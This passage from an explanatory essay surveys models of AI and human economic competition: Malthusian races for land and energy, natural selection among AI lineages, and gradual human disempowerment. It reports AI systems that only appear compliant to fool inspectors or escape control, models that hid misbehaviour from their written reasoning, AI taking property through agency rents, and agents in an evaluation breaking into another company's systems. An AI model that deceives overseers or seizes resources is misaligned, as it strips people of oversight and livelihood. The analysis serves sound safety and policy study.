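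The example assumes that humans multiply until everyone is back at subsistence, which is why the 2.29 humans in the second row are no richer than the one human in the first. If they kept their number at 1 and owned all the land, each would receive about 2.1 units, more than twice what they need to live. The example also assumes that land earns half of all income, which is much too high for a modern economy. A different share would change the population figures, but a person's wage would still be low, because a machine that does eight times as much work costs no more to keep.

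### Korinek's three exceptions

Korinek's general result covers economies with many goods and other production functions. If machines keep getting more productive, both the human wage and the number of humans go to zero, unless one of these conditions holds:

1. AI systems have no property rights, so that humans stay at their maximum.
2. AI systems have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into the goods humans consume.
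3. Human labour is essential for making something that AI systems cannot do without.

The condition about human labour looks the least promising. Once machines can do every task, human work could stay essential only if there were demand for work done specifically by humans, and that demand would have to come from AI systems.

In the model, denying AI systems property would work for as long as the ban lasted. But Korinek notes that sufficiently intelligent machines might collect "agency rents", the extra income that managers or advisers can extract because the owner cannot check everything they do. An AI system that runs a company could direct more and more of the company's revenue into the system's own hardware without owning any shares.

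As for the factors that humans depend on, they need farmland, fresh water and energy, and machines need at least the energy.

The list omits the case in which AI systems own property but humans securely keep some too, which is the case that matters most in the worked example. Korinek's general result does not specify how much land humans hold. If the humans in the example hold a tenth of the land and machines become ten times more productive, so that each machine does 80 units of work, the human wage drops from 0.066 to 0.0066, as the result predicts. But the number of humans rises from 0.41 to 3.83, because their land now earns ten times as much. Their number would go to zero only if they lost land faster than machines gained productivity.

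Humans who securely own a tenth of every fixed factor they need can farm by hand without trading, which in the example supports a tenth of the original population. This also works in an economy with many goods, provided that outsiders don't pollute the water or block the sun. The general result therefore seems to assume that humans own no fixed factors, or that their share keeps shrinking. If so, it shows the danger of losing property much more than it shows that more productive machines must crowd people out.

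### How much electricity machines use now

Electricity is the clearest example of a resource that both humans and AI systems need. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17 per cent more than in the previous year, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Use by centres that specialise in AI grew by 50 per cent. The world consumed 28,600 terawatt-hours that year, according to the agency's figures in Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), so data centres accounted for about 1.7 per cent. That share includes email, video and other uses besides AI.

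The agency's newest forecast, from November 2026, is that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI-optimised centres responsible for about three quarters of the increase, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is still a small share of the world's electricity. However, if data centres' consumption kept growing by 17 per cent a year and world consumption by 3 per cent, as in 2025, data centres would use a tenth of all electricity after about 14 years and half after about 27. No energy agency would endorse the second figure, which is an extrapolation, but the forecast for 2030 is only slightly below this path.

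Greater efficiency has not reduced AI's total energy use. The energy used per task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, but people run many more tasks, and newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. We would expect something similar under a Malthusian model, since it is worth supplying more energy to machines that do more with each unit.

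Investment has grown even faster. In a 2018 discussion with the Darden School of Business, Korinek illustrated the resources going into machines with the 20 billion dollars that technology companies had spent on server farms. In 2025, five large technology companies invested more than 400 billion dollars, though that sum covers more than server farms.

None of this is a Malthusian race yet, because people and companies own the data centres and decide what to run in them, and people use most of what they produce. Electricity isn't a fixed factor at present either. Fatih Birol, director of the International Energy Agency (IEA), expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity over the next ten years, compared with 5,000 in the last ten. TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids* reports that the agency has found no consistent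 link between data centres and higher electricity prices. In places with spare capacity, a large new customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the cost of the grid.

Energy shortages are mostly local. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can currently support. These places are a better guide to competition for energy than the global average, but more power lines would ease their shortages.

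### Could the supply keep growing?

AI systems might expand the supply of resources faster than they use it up. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that superintelligent AI might lift one constraint after another, much as humanity seems to have avoided running out of fossil fuels, and they mention energy from beyond the Earth. On this view, the only ultimate limit is the reachable matter and energy in the universe.

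Humans use an estimated 0.1 per cent of incoming solar energy, which leaves a lot of room for growth. But if energy use grew by 10 per cent a year, it would reach 100 per cent in about 73 years. Even if the true share is ten times smaller, that would take only another 24 years. Long before then, competition for energy would largely become competition for land, because collecting most of the sunlight means covering most of the surface, and crops need that sunlight too.

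Space might also let humans keep the Earth, since machines don't need air or soil and could work in orbit, where sunlight is close to constant. AI systems would then have little use for the land that people live on, which is Korinek's second exception. Energy from space would also limit land prices on Earth, because no AI system would pay more for a field in Kansas than it saves by building its solar panels there rather than in orbit.

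Sites on Earth with roads, cooling water and factories nearby will probably be cheaper than orbit for a long time, so AI systems that expand wherever it is cheapest would compete for land on Earth first. The ceiling on land prices also protects only people who can pay up to it. Someone who earns no more than a very cheap machine costs could be priced out well before land reaches that ceiling.

### Limits on the number of machines

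The race also depends on machines multiplying as far as their resources allow. At the moment they don't multiply on their own. Companies order more chips, and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment limit how many they get. The IEA expects these shortages to last for several years, but they are temporary because factories can make more of all three.

A deliberate limit might last longer. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that humanity could halt AI progress at a chosen point, partly because a graduate student working unnoticed in a garage might create the first superhuman AI. That seems less likely now than it did in 2017. The IEA can track 93 large AI sites by satellite, with a combined capacity of about 17 gigawatts, and sites of that size are too large to hide in a garage. A Malthusian race would also require running billions of copies of an AI system, not just inventing one.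 However, if the energy needed for each task keeps falling as quickly as it has, small sites that are hard to detect could eventually run a great many copies.

In the worked example, a cap raises the wages of people who own nothing, because fewer machines compete with them, but lowers the income of people who own land. Countries whose citizens live mostly on rents would have a reason to refuse it.

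AI systems might also have less use for resources than Omohundro's argument implies. A system built to run a hospital could use more resources, but it may have no use for more than the hospital needs. This would prevent a race for resources only if nearly all systems had such limits, because a few that kept expanding would come to hold most of the resources, even if they had started with very little.

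### A reservation for humans

If progress cannot be halted, Korinek and Stiglitz propose protecting what humans already own. If the law prohibited humans from transferring their land and other scarce factors to AI systems, they could keep using them however high market prices rose. Korinek and Stiglitz call this a human "reservation" in a world dominated by AI. Because people use energy up, they would instead receive permanent rights to a certain flow of it. Alternatively, humans could receive an income adjusted regularly to keep pace with the prices of these factors.

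Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why people might need a ban on sales, even though it sounds paternalistic. First, humans may be less patient than AI systems. Suppose a field earns 100 dollars a year. Someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year values it at 2,000 dollars, and an AI system that discounts at 1 per cent values it at 10,000. At a price of 5,000 dollars, both gain by their own valuations. Second, the AI system may earn more from the field than any human could, so it can outbid human buyers even if it is no more patient than they are.

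A landowner who sells on these terms and buys shares that keep up with the price of land has only exchanged one kind of property for another. If she spends the money or picks the wrong shares, she loses, and so do her children, who never agreed to the sale. So the case for a ban rests less on the seller's interests than on those of people born after the sale.

The ban on selling land probably shouldn't extend to renting. In the worked example, humans can maintain their original population with about 27 per cent of the land if they rent it to the machine economy at the full market rate, but they need all of it if they farm by hand and don't trade. With machines ten times as productive, the share they need to live on rents falls to about 2.5 per cent. The law would have to limit the length of leases, since a 999-year lease is effectively a sale.

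The unhappy history of Native American reservations is relevant here. In 1887 the United States Congress passed the Dawes Act, which divided much of the tribes' common land into private plots that the owners could eventually sell, and opened much of the rest to settlers. Tribal landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934. Some owners sold their plots and others lost them over unpaid taxes, but most of the land was lost because the stronger party changed the law.

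A ban on sales would not stop AI systems from revoking humans' property rights, which is why Korinek and Stiglitz include a caveat about this. AI systems may have their own reasons to respect property, but their incentive to break the rules grows as they become more productive. When machines in the example become ten times as productive, the rent on the tenth of the land that humans own rises from about 0.4 to about 3.8. The higher rent allows humans to live on so little land, but it also increases what an AI system would gain by taking that land.

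## Natural selection among AI systems, and when it favours helping humans

An AI system that would gain by taking people's land might still leave them alone if it needed them for something else. Samuel Butler, who later became a novelist, made this conjecture in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press dated 13 June 1863. Butler thought that machines were evolving much faster than animals and expected them to replace humanity as the dominant form of life. He also expected them to treat people kindly, because they would depend on people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones, much as people depend on livestock.

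Butler did not find this comforting. His letter, reprinted in Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, calls for "war to the death" against machines. In *Erewhon* (1872), the novel that grew out of *Darwin Among the Machines*, people have destroyed every machine invented after a certain date. The comparison with livestock also points to a weakness in the conjecture, because farmers look after animals only as long as they need them, as the decline of the farm horse showed.

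### Why selection might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition among companies and among armed forces to make the most influential AI systems selfish. In lecture slides with the same title, Hendrycks (2024) gives the argument in three steps:

1. Evolution by natural selection produces selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
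3. Future AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish, which will erode human control.

Natural selection does not require living things. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies*, uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and those traits affect how well they survive and reproduce. AI systems arguably meet all three. Companies train models that behave differently from one another, base new models on the ones that did well, and run more copies of those that make more money.

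*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. A system can be selfish in this sense without caring about itself. For example, an AI system that helps engineers build a more capable successor that is harder to understand is selfish, even if the engineers wanted that successor.

The argument is weak in its step from selection to selfishness, because the result depends on who does the selecting. *The Selfish Machine* compares AI development to domestication. Dogs are tamer than wolves because people chose which animals to breed, and companies and customers can likewise choose docile, obedient AI systems, even in a ruthless market. The paper accepts Hendrycks's conclusion only for superintelligent systems that end up "going feral", meaning they reproduce and compete without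 human supervision. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, also think that systems built to pursue their own survival are unlikely to predominate, since they are risky and have little economic use.

Domestication is a good but limited reply, because breeders can select only for what they can see. They can tell when a dog bites, but an AI system may behave well only while someone is testing it. Buyers also want a system to be docile towards them but not necessarily towards everyone else, which is how people have bred guard dogs for thousands of years.

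### Moravec's comparison with competing species

Moravec hoped that taxes on robot industries would pay for humanity's retirement, but he was much gloomier about what would happen without them. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he wrote that species almost never survive a meeting with superior competitors. His example was South America, which the isthmus of Panama joined to North America about three million years ago. In his account, northern mammals then moved south and wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that robots in a completely free market would do the same to humans by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space, as in the Malthusian race.

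The fossil record is less one-sided than this. Opossums, porcupines and armadillos spread north from South America and still live in the United States. Many of South America's marsupial-like predators also seem to have died out before the big northern cats arrived, so those cats can't have outcompeted them.

A more serious limit is that the marsupials had no part in breeding the newcomers and supplied nothing they needed. Humans design AI systems, decide which ones to copy and provide their chips and electricity. Figs and the wasps that pollinate them are a closer comparison, since neither can reproduce without the other. Some wasps lay their eggs in a fig without pollinating it, and some fig trees drop such figs early, which kills the wasps' young. Wasps on these trees keep pollinating because they depend on the figs to reproduce, and those that don't pollinate lose more of their young.

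### How helping humans could pay

Lo and Zhao ask whether human responses could have the same effect on AI systems. Helping humans can spread among these systems only if humans reward the particular ones that helped them. It isn't enough for the systems to depend on humans. Suppose one company's models spend part of their earnings on public health. People live longer and can maintain more data centres, but this benefits every model family, including those that spent nothing. The family that paid for it has less money and no advantage over its competitors.

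In Lo and Zhao's model, humans get the chance to do this when something breaks. The model follows lineages, which are groups of AI instances that share a policy passed on from one training and deployment cycle to the next. An instance is the fixed amount of computing needed to run one copy of a reference model. Because the instances of a lineage share infrastructure and weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), a single fault can disable them all, even when many are running. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem.

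A generation of AI systems is one cycle, lasting three months to a year, so 25 to 120 of them fit into a human generation. In a normal cycle, an instance can spend all its resources on making more copies, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed, or give up part of them to provide a service to humans, which they call aligned. After a shared failure, the lineage restores some instances by itself and humans restore others, favouring those that helped.

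Helping humans then works like insurance against shared failures. It slows a lineage's growth a little in normal cycles but protects the lineage when it would otherwise lose almost everything. Since growth compounds, avoiding one near-total loss can make up for many small slowdowns. AI systems don't have to understand or intend this, because lineages that happen to be well insured end up larger.

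### The aligned share

The aligned share f is the fraction of a lineage's activity that benefits humans at a cost to its own replication. If humans help only after failures, the average growth rate of a lineage, in logarithms, is

$$p\ln\left[(1-s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H\right] + (1-p)\ln\left[m(1-fc)\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the share that grows fastest:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{1-s}{r} - (1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}, \qquad r = 2s-1$$

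A result below zero counts as zero, and one above one counts as one. The symbols mean the following:

- p is the probability of a shared failure in any one cycle.
- c is the fraction of its normal growth that an instance gives up by helping humans.
- s is the targeting accuracy, the probability that humans restore an instance that helped them. They restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The formula requires s to be above one half, since at one half humans restore both kinds equally often and selection favours no help at all.
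- r is the difference between those two probabilities.
- h<sub>A</sub> is the number of instances that the lineage can restore by itself after a failure, for each one it had before.
- h<sub>H</sub> is the number that human help adds for each instance people choose to restore.
- m is the number of copies that a self-directed instance produces in a normal cycle. It drops out of the formula.

The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which is higher when failures are common and helping takes few resources. The next term subtracts the protection that self-directed instances get by mistake, and the last subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

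Lo and Zhao do not estimate these quantities for real systems, so this example uses invented numbers, and the arithmetic is not theirs. Suppose a lineage has a 2 per cent chance of a shared failure in each cycle (p) and helping reduces its growth by 5 per cent (c), so p/c is 0.4. Humans survive in the long run only if the aligned share is above 0.30.

| Targeting accuracy s | Own repair relative to human repair | Aligned share | Humans |
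|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.351 | Persist |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.216 | Decline |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | Decline |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.204 | Decline |

In this example, humans die out if they get only nine out of ten decisions right, even though AI systems still spend a fifth of their activity on helping them. Humans need an accuracy of about 96 per cent to survive. Even perfect accuracy doesn't save them if the lineage's own repairs become a fifth as effective as theirs.

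The advantage of partial help is large. If targeting is perfect and human help restores one instance for each one that people choose, then after 100 cycles with two failures, the lineage with an aligned share of 0.351 is about 11 times as large as one that never helps and about four times as large as one that always helps.

These results assume that humans give AI systems nothing in normal cycles. Rewards would change them. Let B be the extra growth that a rewarded instance receives, as a fraction of its normal growth. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours full alignment whenever rB is at least c, because an instance then gains at least as much as it loses by helping, even without failures. In the example with 90 per cent accuracy, a reward of 6.25 per cent is enough. Customers already pay for useful AI systems, and that money helps to fund new ones. But they pay for what is useful to them,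 which may not be good for people in general, and a reward works only if it goes mostly to the systems that deserve it.

### When some help is not enough

The required share of 0.30 comes from a separate equation for the human population. Lo and Zhao assume that its growth rate is

$$g + \Lambda(\nu)\left[f\beta_+ - (1-f)\beta_-\right]$$

Here g is the growth rate without AI and ν is the number of AI instances per person. Λ, which rises with ν, measures how strongly AI activity affects people. β<sub>+</sub> is the benefit of aligned activity and β<sub>−</sub> is the harm from self-directed activity. If Λ can rise without limit, AI activity eventually outweighs everything else, and humans survive only if

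$$f > \frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

A required share of 0.30 therefore means that a unit of aligned activity does about 2.3 times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm. If the good and the harm were equal, the required share would be 0.5, and the lineage in the example could not reach that share even with perfect targeting and no repairs of its own.

Humans die out below the required share only if AI systems can outgrow them unaided. With M cycles in a human generation, Lo and Zhao's condition is

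$$M\left[p\ln h_A + (1-p)\ln m\right] > g$$

The expression in brackets is the growth rate of a fully self-directed lineage that gets no human help. In the example, a lineage that can save a twentieth of its instances after a failure keeps growing without people if it expands by more than about 6.3 per cent in a normal cycle.

This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because the model treats all growth in normal cycles as the lineage's own, while at present that growth depends on chips and power stations built by people. If people stopped building them, m would soon drop below one and AI systems would die out as their hardware wore out. The condition describes a world in which machines can run mines, chip factories and power grids without people.

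### How the protection erodes

Lo and Zhao find three ways the incentive to help humans can disappear. One is that a lineage can invest in repairing itself. In the example with perfect targeting, giving up 1 per cent of growth to help humans saves an extra 20 per cent of instances after a failure. Once giving up the same 1 per cent for backup hardware saves more than that, selection favours the hardware, and the aligned share drops to zero at once. The lineage is still protected against failures, but humans no longer benefit.

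AI systems can also become too numerous for people to look after. If humans can carry out only a fixed number of repairs, each instance gets less help as the AI population grows. In the example, the aligned share falls below 0.30 when the population has slightly more than doubled, and reaches zero after about an eightfold increase. This is more likely when each repair takes separate labour, as with replacing burnt-out servers, than when engineers can write a software patch once and apply it everywhere.

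The third problem is free riding among humans. Checking how AI systems behave takes time and money, but everyone benefits from the resulting good behaviour. Lo and Zhao divide humans into people who target their help and people who restore systems at random, and assume that children inherit the habit. If everyone benefits equally from aligned systems, those who target have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. Targeting can survive if it brings some private benefit, but only when enough people already do it. In the example, about 61 per cent of people would have to target perfectly before selection favoured any help, and about 91 per cent before it favoured enough help.

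This is the least convincing of the three. Societies don't usually wait for natural selection to solve such problems. They pay food inspectors out of taxes, so nobody has to choose between testing their own milk and relying on the neighbours to do it. They could pay for inspections of AI systems in the same way. Free riding could still be a problem between countries, since a country that spends nothing on inspections benefits from the work of the others.

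### Full dependence as protection

The case for Butler's conjecture is strongest when AI systems cannot repair themselves. In that case, Lo and Zhao prove that the human population cannot shrink to zero, even if the aligned share is too low. As people become scarcer, they can restore fewer AI systems, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. With fewer AI systems, humans suffer less harm and their numbers can recover. In one simulation, the two populations rise and fall in turn, somewhat like lynx and hares. The proof assumes an upper limit on how strongly AI can affect human population growth.

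Humans get this reprieve because the AI population collapses when it harms the people who maintain it. No lineage in the model holds back in order to keep humans alive.

This protection is also very weak. The proof rules out a steady decline to zero but sets no lower limit on the population. A simulated population can recover from any number above zero, but a real population of a few hundred people could die out from disease or bad luck. People could also survive without being free. If a few thousand technicians could maintain every data centre, AI systems would need only those technicians, who would be in much the same position as Butler's livestock.

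Once AI systems can carry out some repairs themselves, the outcome may depend on luck. More humans can provide more help, which makes alignment more valuable to AI lineages, and more alignment allows humans to multiply further. The same feedback can also reduce both alignment and the human population. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories with the same starting point that differed only in when failures occurred. In 52 per cent of them, the aligned share passed the required level within ten human generations. Early failures can help humans by slowing the growth of AI systems while the human population is still building up its ability to repair them.

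### Penalties and imperfect evaluation

Humans can currently refuse to deploy or fund an AI system that behaves badly, without waiting for a failure. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that reduces how much a system can replicate. If inspectors never made mistakes and nobody could evade them, selection would favour compliance whenever the penalty reduced replication more than helping did.

Inspectors make mistakes, and an AI system may lose less growth by fooling them than by complying. Lo and Zhao give an example in which inspectors misjudge one system in ten. Complying reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, appearing compliant by 15 per cent, and escaping human control altogether by 20 per cent, all relative to a system that does none of these and receives no penalty.

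| Penalty | Openly self-directed | Compliant | Only appears compliant | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30 per cent | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90 per cent | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Selection favours compliance only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Harsher penalties backfire because they also hit compliant systems that inspectors misjudge, while systems that specialise in deception always pass inspection. If deception were easier than compliance, no penalty would work. Better inspection therefore helps more than harsher punishment, especially if it makes deception harder.

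Training already provides some evidence of this pattern. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped writing about it.

Alignment that depends on penalties tends to fade when the penalties end. Suppose that helping humans puts a system at a 5 per cent disadvantage per cycle, that humans restore systems at random, and that failures are rare. Over 50 cycles, or one human generation, a fully aligned lineage then shrinks to about 8 per cent of its former size relative to a self-directed one. The decline can be much slower if humans keep targeting their help. In other simulations, the average aligned share was still at least 0.87 in the first generation after controls ended, so people living then would have had little reason to worry, even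 though the share in one simulation was heading for 0.20.

Humans can also lose the ability to impose penalties. A country that cannot run its hospitals without AI can hardly threaten to switch the AI off. Lo and Zhao assume that staying independent of AI slows human growth and helps only when AI systems fail. If it reduces growth by 30 per cent and there is a 10 per cent chance of such a failure in each generation, selection favours independence in only a third of cases. Less independence survives as AI systems become more reliable.

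### Doubts about the model

These results depend heavily on the equation for human growth, which Lo and Zhao acknowledge they did not derive from an economic model of production or resources. They assume that self-directed AI activity reduces human population growth, without modelling how, and the finding that humans die out depends on this assumption. If self-directed systems did no harm, perhaps because they worked in orbit or because humans securely owned enough land, the required share would be zero and people would survive without any help from AI.

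Population growth is also a poor measure of human welfare. People in rich countries have fewer children than people in poor ones, mostly by choice. An AI system that made everyone healthier and richer might well reduce the birth rate, which would count as harm in the equation. The equation also has the population growing forever without AI, which is hard to reconcile with today's low birth rates. Finally, it gives every AI instance an equal share of the harm, although a single system that helped someone design a pathogen could do more damage than a million that only used electricity.

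Another doubtful assumption is that the instances of a lineage choose their behaviour independently. Lo and Zhao also examine the opposite case, in which all instances act alike. The lineage then cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the worked example, this changes the aligned share from 0.351 to 1 if targeting is perfect, and from 0.216 to 0 if it is 90 per cent accurate. Real systems seem to lie between the two cases. In 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents in an evaluation at OpenAI took part in breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

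The model also assumes that AI lineages always have the aligned share that grows fastest under current conditions. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, lineages took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least three centuries, to get close to that share. Laws and technology would change many times in that period. Lo and Zhao also define alignment by behaviour, so the model leaves out AI systems that understand the selection pressure on them and plan around it.

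Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. They drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative, and the aligned share exceeded the required share in 2.4 per cent of them. Nobody knows the true ranges, so this figure is not the probability of survival. Making four of the ranges more favourable raised it to 99.7 per cent, and adding a 20 per cent reward in normal cycles to the original ranges raised it to 36.4 per cent. The sensitivity to rewards is more informative than any single percentage because people can set rewards.

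### A model of mutual benefit

Chakraborty (2026) reaches a more hopeful result in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, using a different kind of model based on mutualism, the ecological relationship in which two species both benefit from living together. In the model, humans supply AI systems with data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and AI systems supply prediction, coordination and physical work. Each human and each AI system has levels of physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and each AI system also has a level of development.

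Chakraborty combines these into one score for society:

$$J = \alpha S + \beta U + \gamma R + \delta D - \lambda C$$

The terms are safety (S), mutual usefulness (U), reversibility (R), freedom for AI to develop (D), and conflict (C). The Greek letters are their weights. He then assumes that society always changes in whatever direction raises J fastest.

Under this assumption, he proves that at least one equilibrium exists. He also finds that there is exactly one, and that society ends up there from any starting point, if self-regulation, governance and penalties for conflict together dampen change more strongly than mutual benefit amplifies it.

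A version with a single variable x shows why this works. If x changes at the rate b − ax, where b is outside support and a is the amount of damping, it settles at b/a whenever a is positive. But doubling the damping halves that level, so if x is human viability, a society could be stable while its people are miserable.

Chakraborty's simulations, which use a simplified version of the model, are less reassuring than the theorem. He varied the initial levels of AI development and governance. About 52.5 per cent of the starting points led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI, and 7 per cent to a state with little benefit for anyone. The starting point would make no difference if the stability condition held, so the condition must not hold in these simulations. He describes them as tests of the model's internal logic rather than measurements of real societies.

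Even where the condition holds, stability differs from an evolutionary incentive. A system is stable if it returns to its old state after a disturbance, as long as everyone keeps following the same rules. The evolutionary incentive depends on whether someone who breaks the rules does better than those who keep them. A fishery, for example, can be stable because its stocks recover after a bad year if every boat respects its quota. But a boat that ignores its quota earns more than the others, and if nobody stops it, more boats will copy it until the stocks collapse.

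In Chakraborty's model, everyone moves towards a higher score for society as a whole, so no AI lineage can stop helping humans and outgrow its competitors while still enjoying the benefits that the others provide. He acknowledges that the model doesn't yet include strategic adaptation, hidden information or deliberate misrepresentation. Selection would favour these behaviours if they led to faster growth than cooperation.

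## How humans could lose influence without open conflict

Humans could lose control of their institutions even if every AI system were honest and did what its owner asked. In their case for gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons why institutions serve people at all:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, though far from all of it.
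2. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot function without human work, taxes, consent and attention.
3. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply ends this dependence, and it makes deliberate steering harder too.
4. Firms and states that replace people quickly outcompete those that hold back.
5. People who lose influence in one area find it harder to defend in others, so they can no longer correct the course.
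6. In the end they cannot command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

How much influence humans would lose depends largely on how much of it comes from institutions needing them, rather than from people deliberately steering those institutions. A city runs its buses on time partly because voters would punish the mayor for late ones, and partly because employers need their staff to get to work. If employers no longer needed human staff, only the pressure from voters would remain. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the importance of this dependence is hard to see, because no society has ever been without it.

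People can delegate decisions without being disempowered, as they do with accountants and civil servants, whom they can still overrule or replace. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Even then, they could remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority.

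### The economy

In today's economy, people mostly produce things for other people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and workers receive about 60 per cent of GDP. Firms ship coffee across oceans because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because they earn wages. If machines did the work, the money would go to whoever controlled the machines, and firms would produce what those buyers wanted.

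Competition pushes firms to replace people with machines, and so do regulations. An employer who hires a person has to deal with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, few of which apply to software. Expectations add to this pressure. A student who thinks AI will soon read X-rays won't spend ten years becoming a radiologist, so hospitals will have fewer radiologists and will need the AI sooner.

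*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* derives a similar effect for investment. Workers' savings help finance the economy, but the optimal reliance on them declines as labour income falls. This decline can start while those savings are still useful, in anticipation of lower labour income. If so, workers could lose some economic leverage before they lose their wages.

The milder outcome is a relative loss, in which people live well on dividends or state payments while most of the economy builds computing centres for purposes that mean nothing to them. The loss becomes absolute if people can no longer afford land, energy and food, as in the Malthusian race. It could also become absolute if people made up so little of the market that firms stopped maintaining the supply chains people depend on. For example, someone with diabetes could lose access to insulin if there were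 too few other paying customers to keep a factory open.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now, these have all needed people to spread them, which has limited the harm they can do. The Shakers, an American religious group that required celibacy, had several thousand members before the Civil War and now have only a handful. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep spreading a harmful one after it had ruined its human followers.

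An early example of an idea passing between machines dates from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began producing a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model, Meta's Llama 3.1. The harm was small. Sydney is only a partial example of machine culture spreading without people, because people did most of the spreading.

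The paper compares a relative loss of cultural influence to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and reach more people than ever, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries they live in. Human culture could likewise flourish while AI systems produced and consumed most of what was new. The loss would be absolute if AI-made content could reliably override people's judgement, or if people could neither understand culture nor benefit from it.

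*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, objects that people with money will still decide what sells. It adds that people who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who do well. Such copying probably protects people from harm that shows quickly, but it works less well if culture changes what people want, because they may then spend their money on things that weaken them, as gamblers do.

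### The state

A state that needs educated workers has to build schools, and educated people tend to demand a say. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within about two generations. A state that gets its work and revenue from machines has less reason to build schools.

Rulers also need people who will carry out their orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces did not fire on them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. A government with automated police would not depend on officers being willing to shoot, and with good enough surveillance it might prevent such a march from forming.

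If humans lose influence only in relative terms, crime is low, public services are excellent and elections take place on schedule. But politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, and other AI systems draft and apply them, so replacing the politicians changes very little. In an absolute loss, the government would treat people as a security risk and take away basic freedoms, under laws that nobody could follow without a machine's help.

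Regaining control of the government might not be enough to restore human influence. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the power of autonomous AI comes from neither law nor the state, and that such AI can bypass the state except when the state is a customer.

### How each loss makes the others worse

Governments regulate firms and public opinion restrains governments, but firms can also influence both. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and each success would give them more money for the next campaign.

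Using one institution to repair another also has a drawback. If wages disappear, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI and pay everyone an income. People would then rely on the state for their living when it no longer needs them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the remedy works only while the state keeps serving its citizens.

Humans could begin to lose influence well before machines can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. These teams will win contracts if they are more efficient, even if their work no longer reflects human values. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which people delegate decisions to AI because it is faster,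 lose the skills to make those decisions, and then find it harder to resist delegating more. Both mechanisms are plausible, but it is still a conjecture that they could disempower a whole society.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a country collects 100 billion dollars a year in taxes, 80 billion from its people's wages and spending and 20 billion from companies. AI firms then take over most of the work, and tax revenue triples to 300 billion, with 270 billion from those firms and 30 billion from people. The government pays everyone a generous income, and nobody loses the right to vote.

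The government's incentives have changed, though. A training programme that raised people's tax payments by a tenth used to increase revenue by 8 per cent, and now increases it by 1 per cent. A general strike that stopped those payments for a month used to cost the government nearly 7 per cent of the year's revenue, and now costs it less than 1 per cent. But if the AI firms move a tenth of their business abroad, the government loses 9 per cent of its revenue. A finance minister with limited time will therefore give priority to the firms.

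Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives on income that does not come from its citizens' work, such as oil revenue. *Position* (2026) applies this idea to AI and urges governments to tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense, but a tax that raised enough money to replace wages would also give the state a large income that did not depend on citizens' work.

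### Evidence from oil-producing countries

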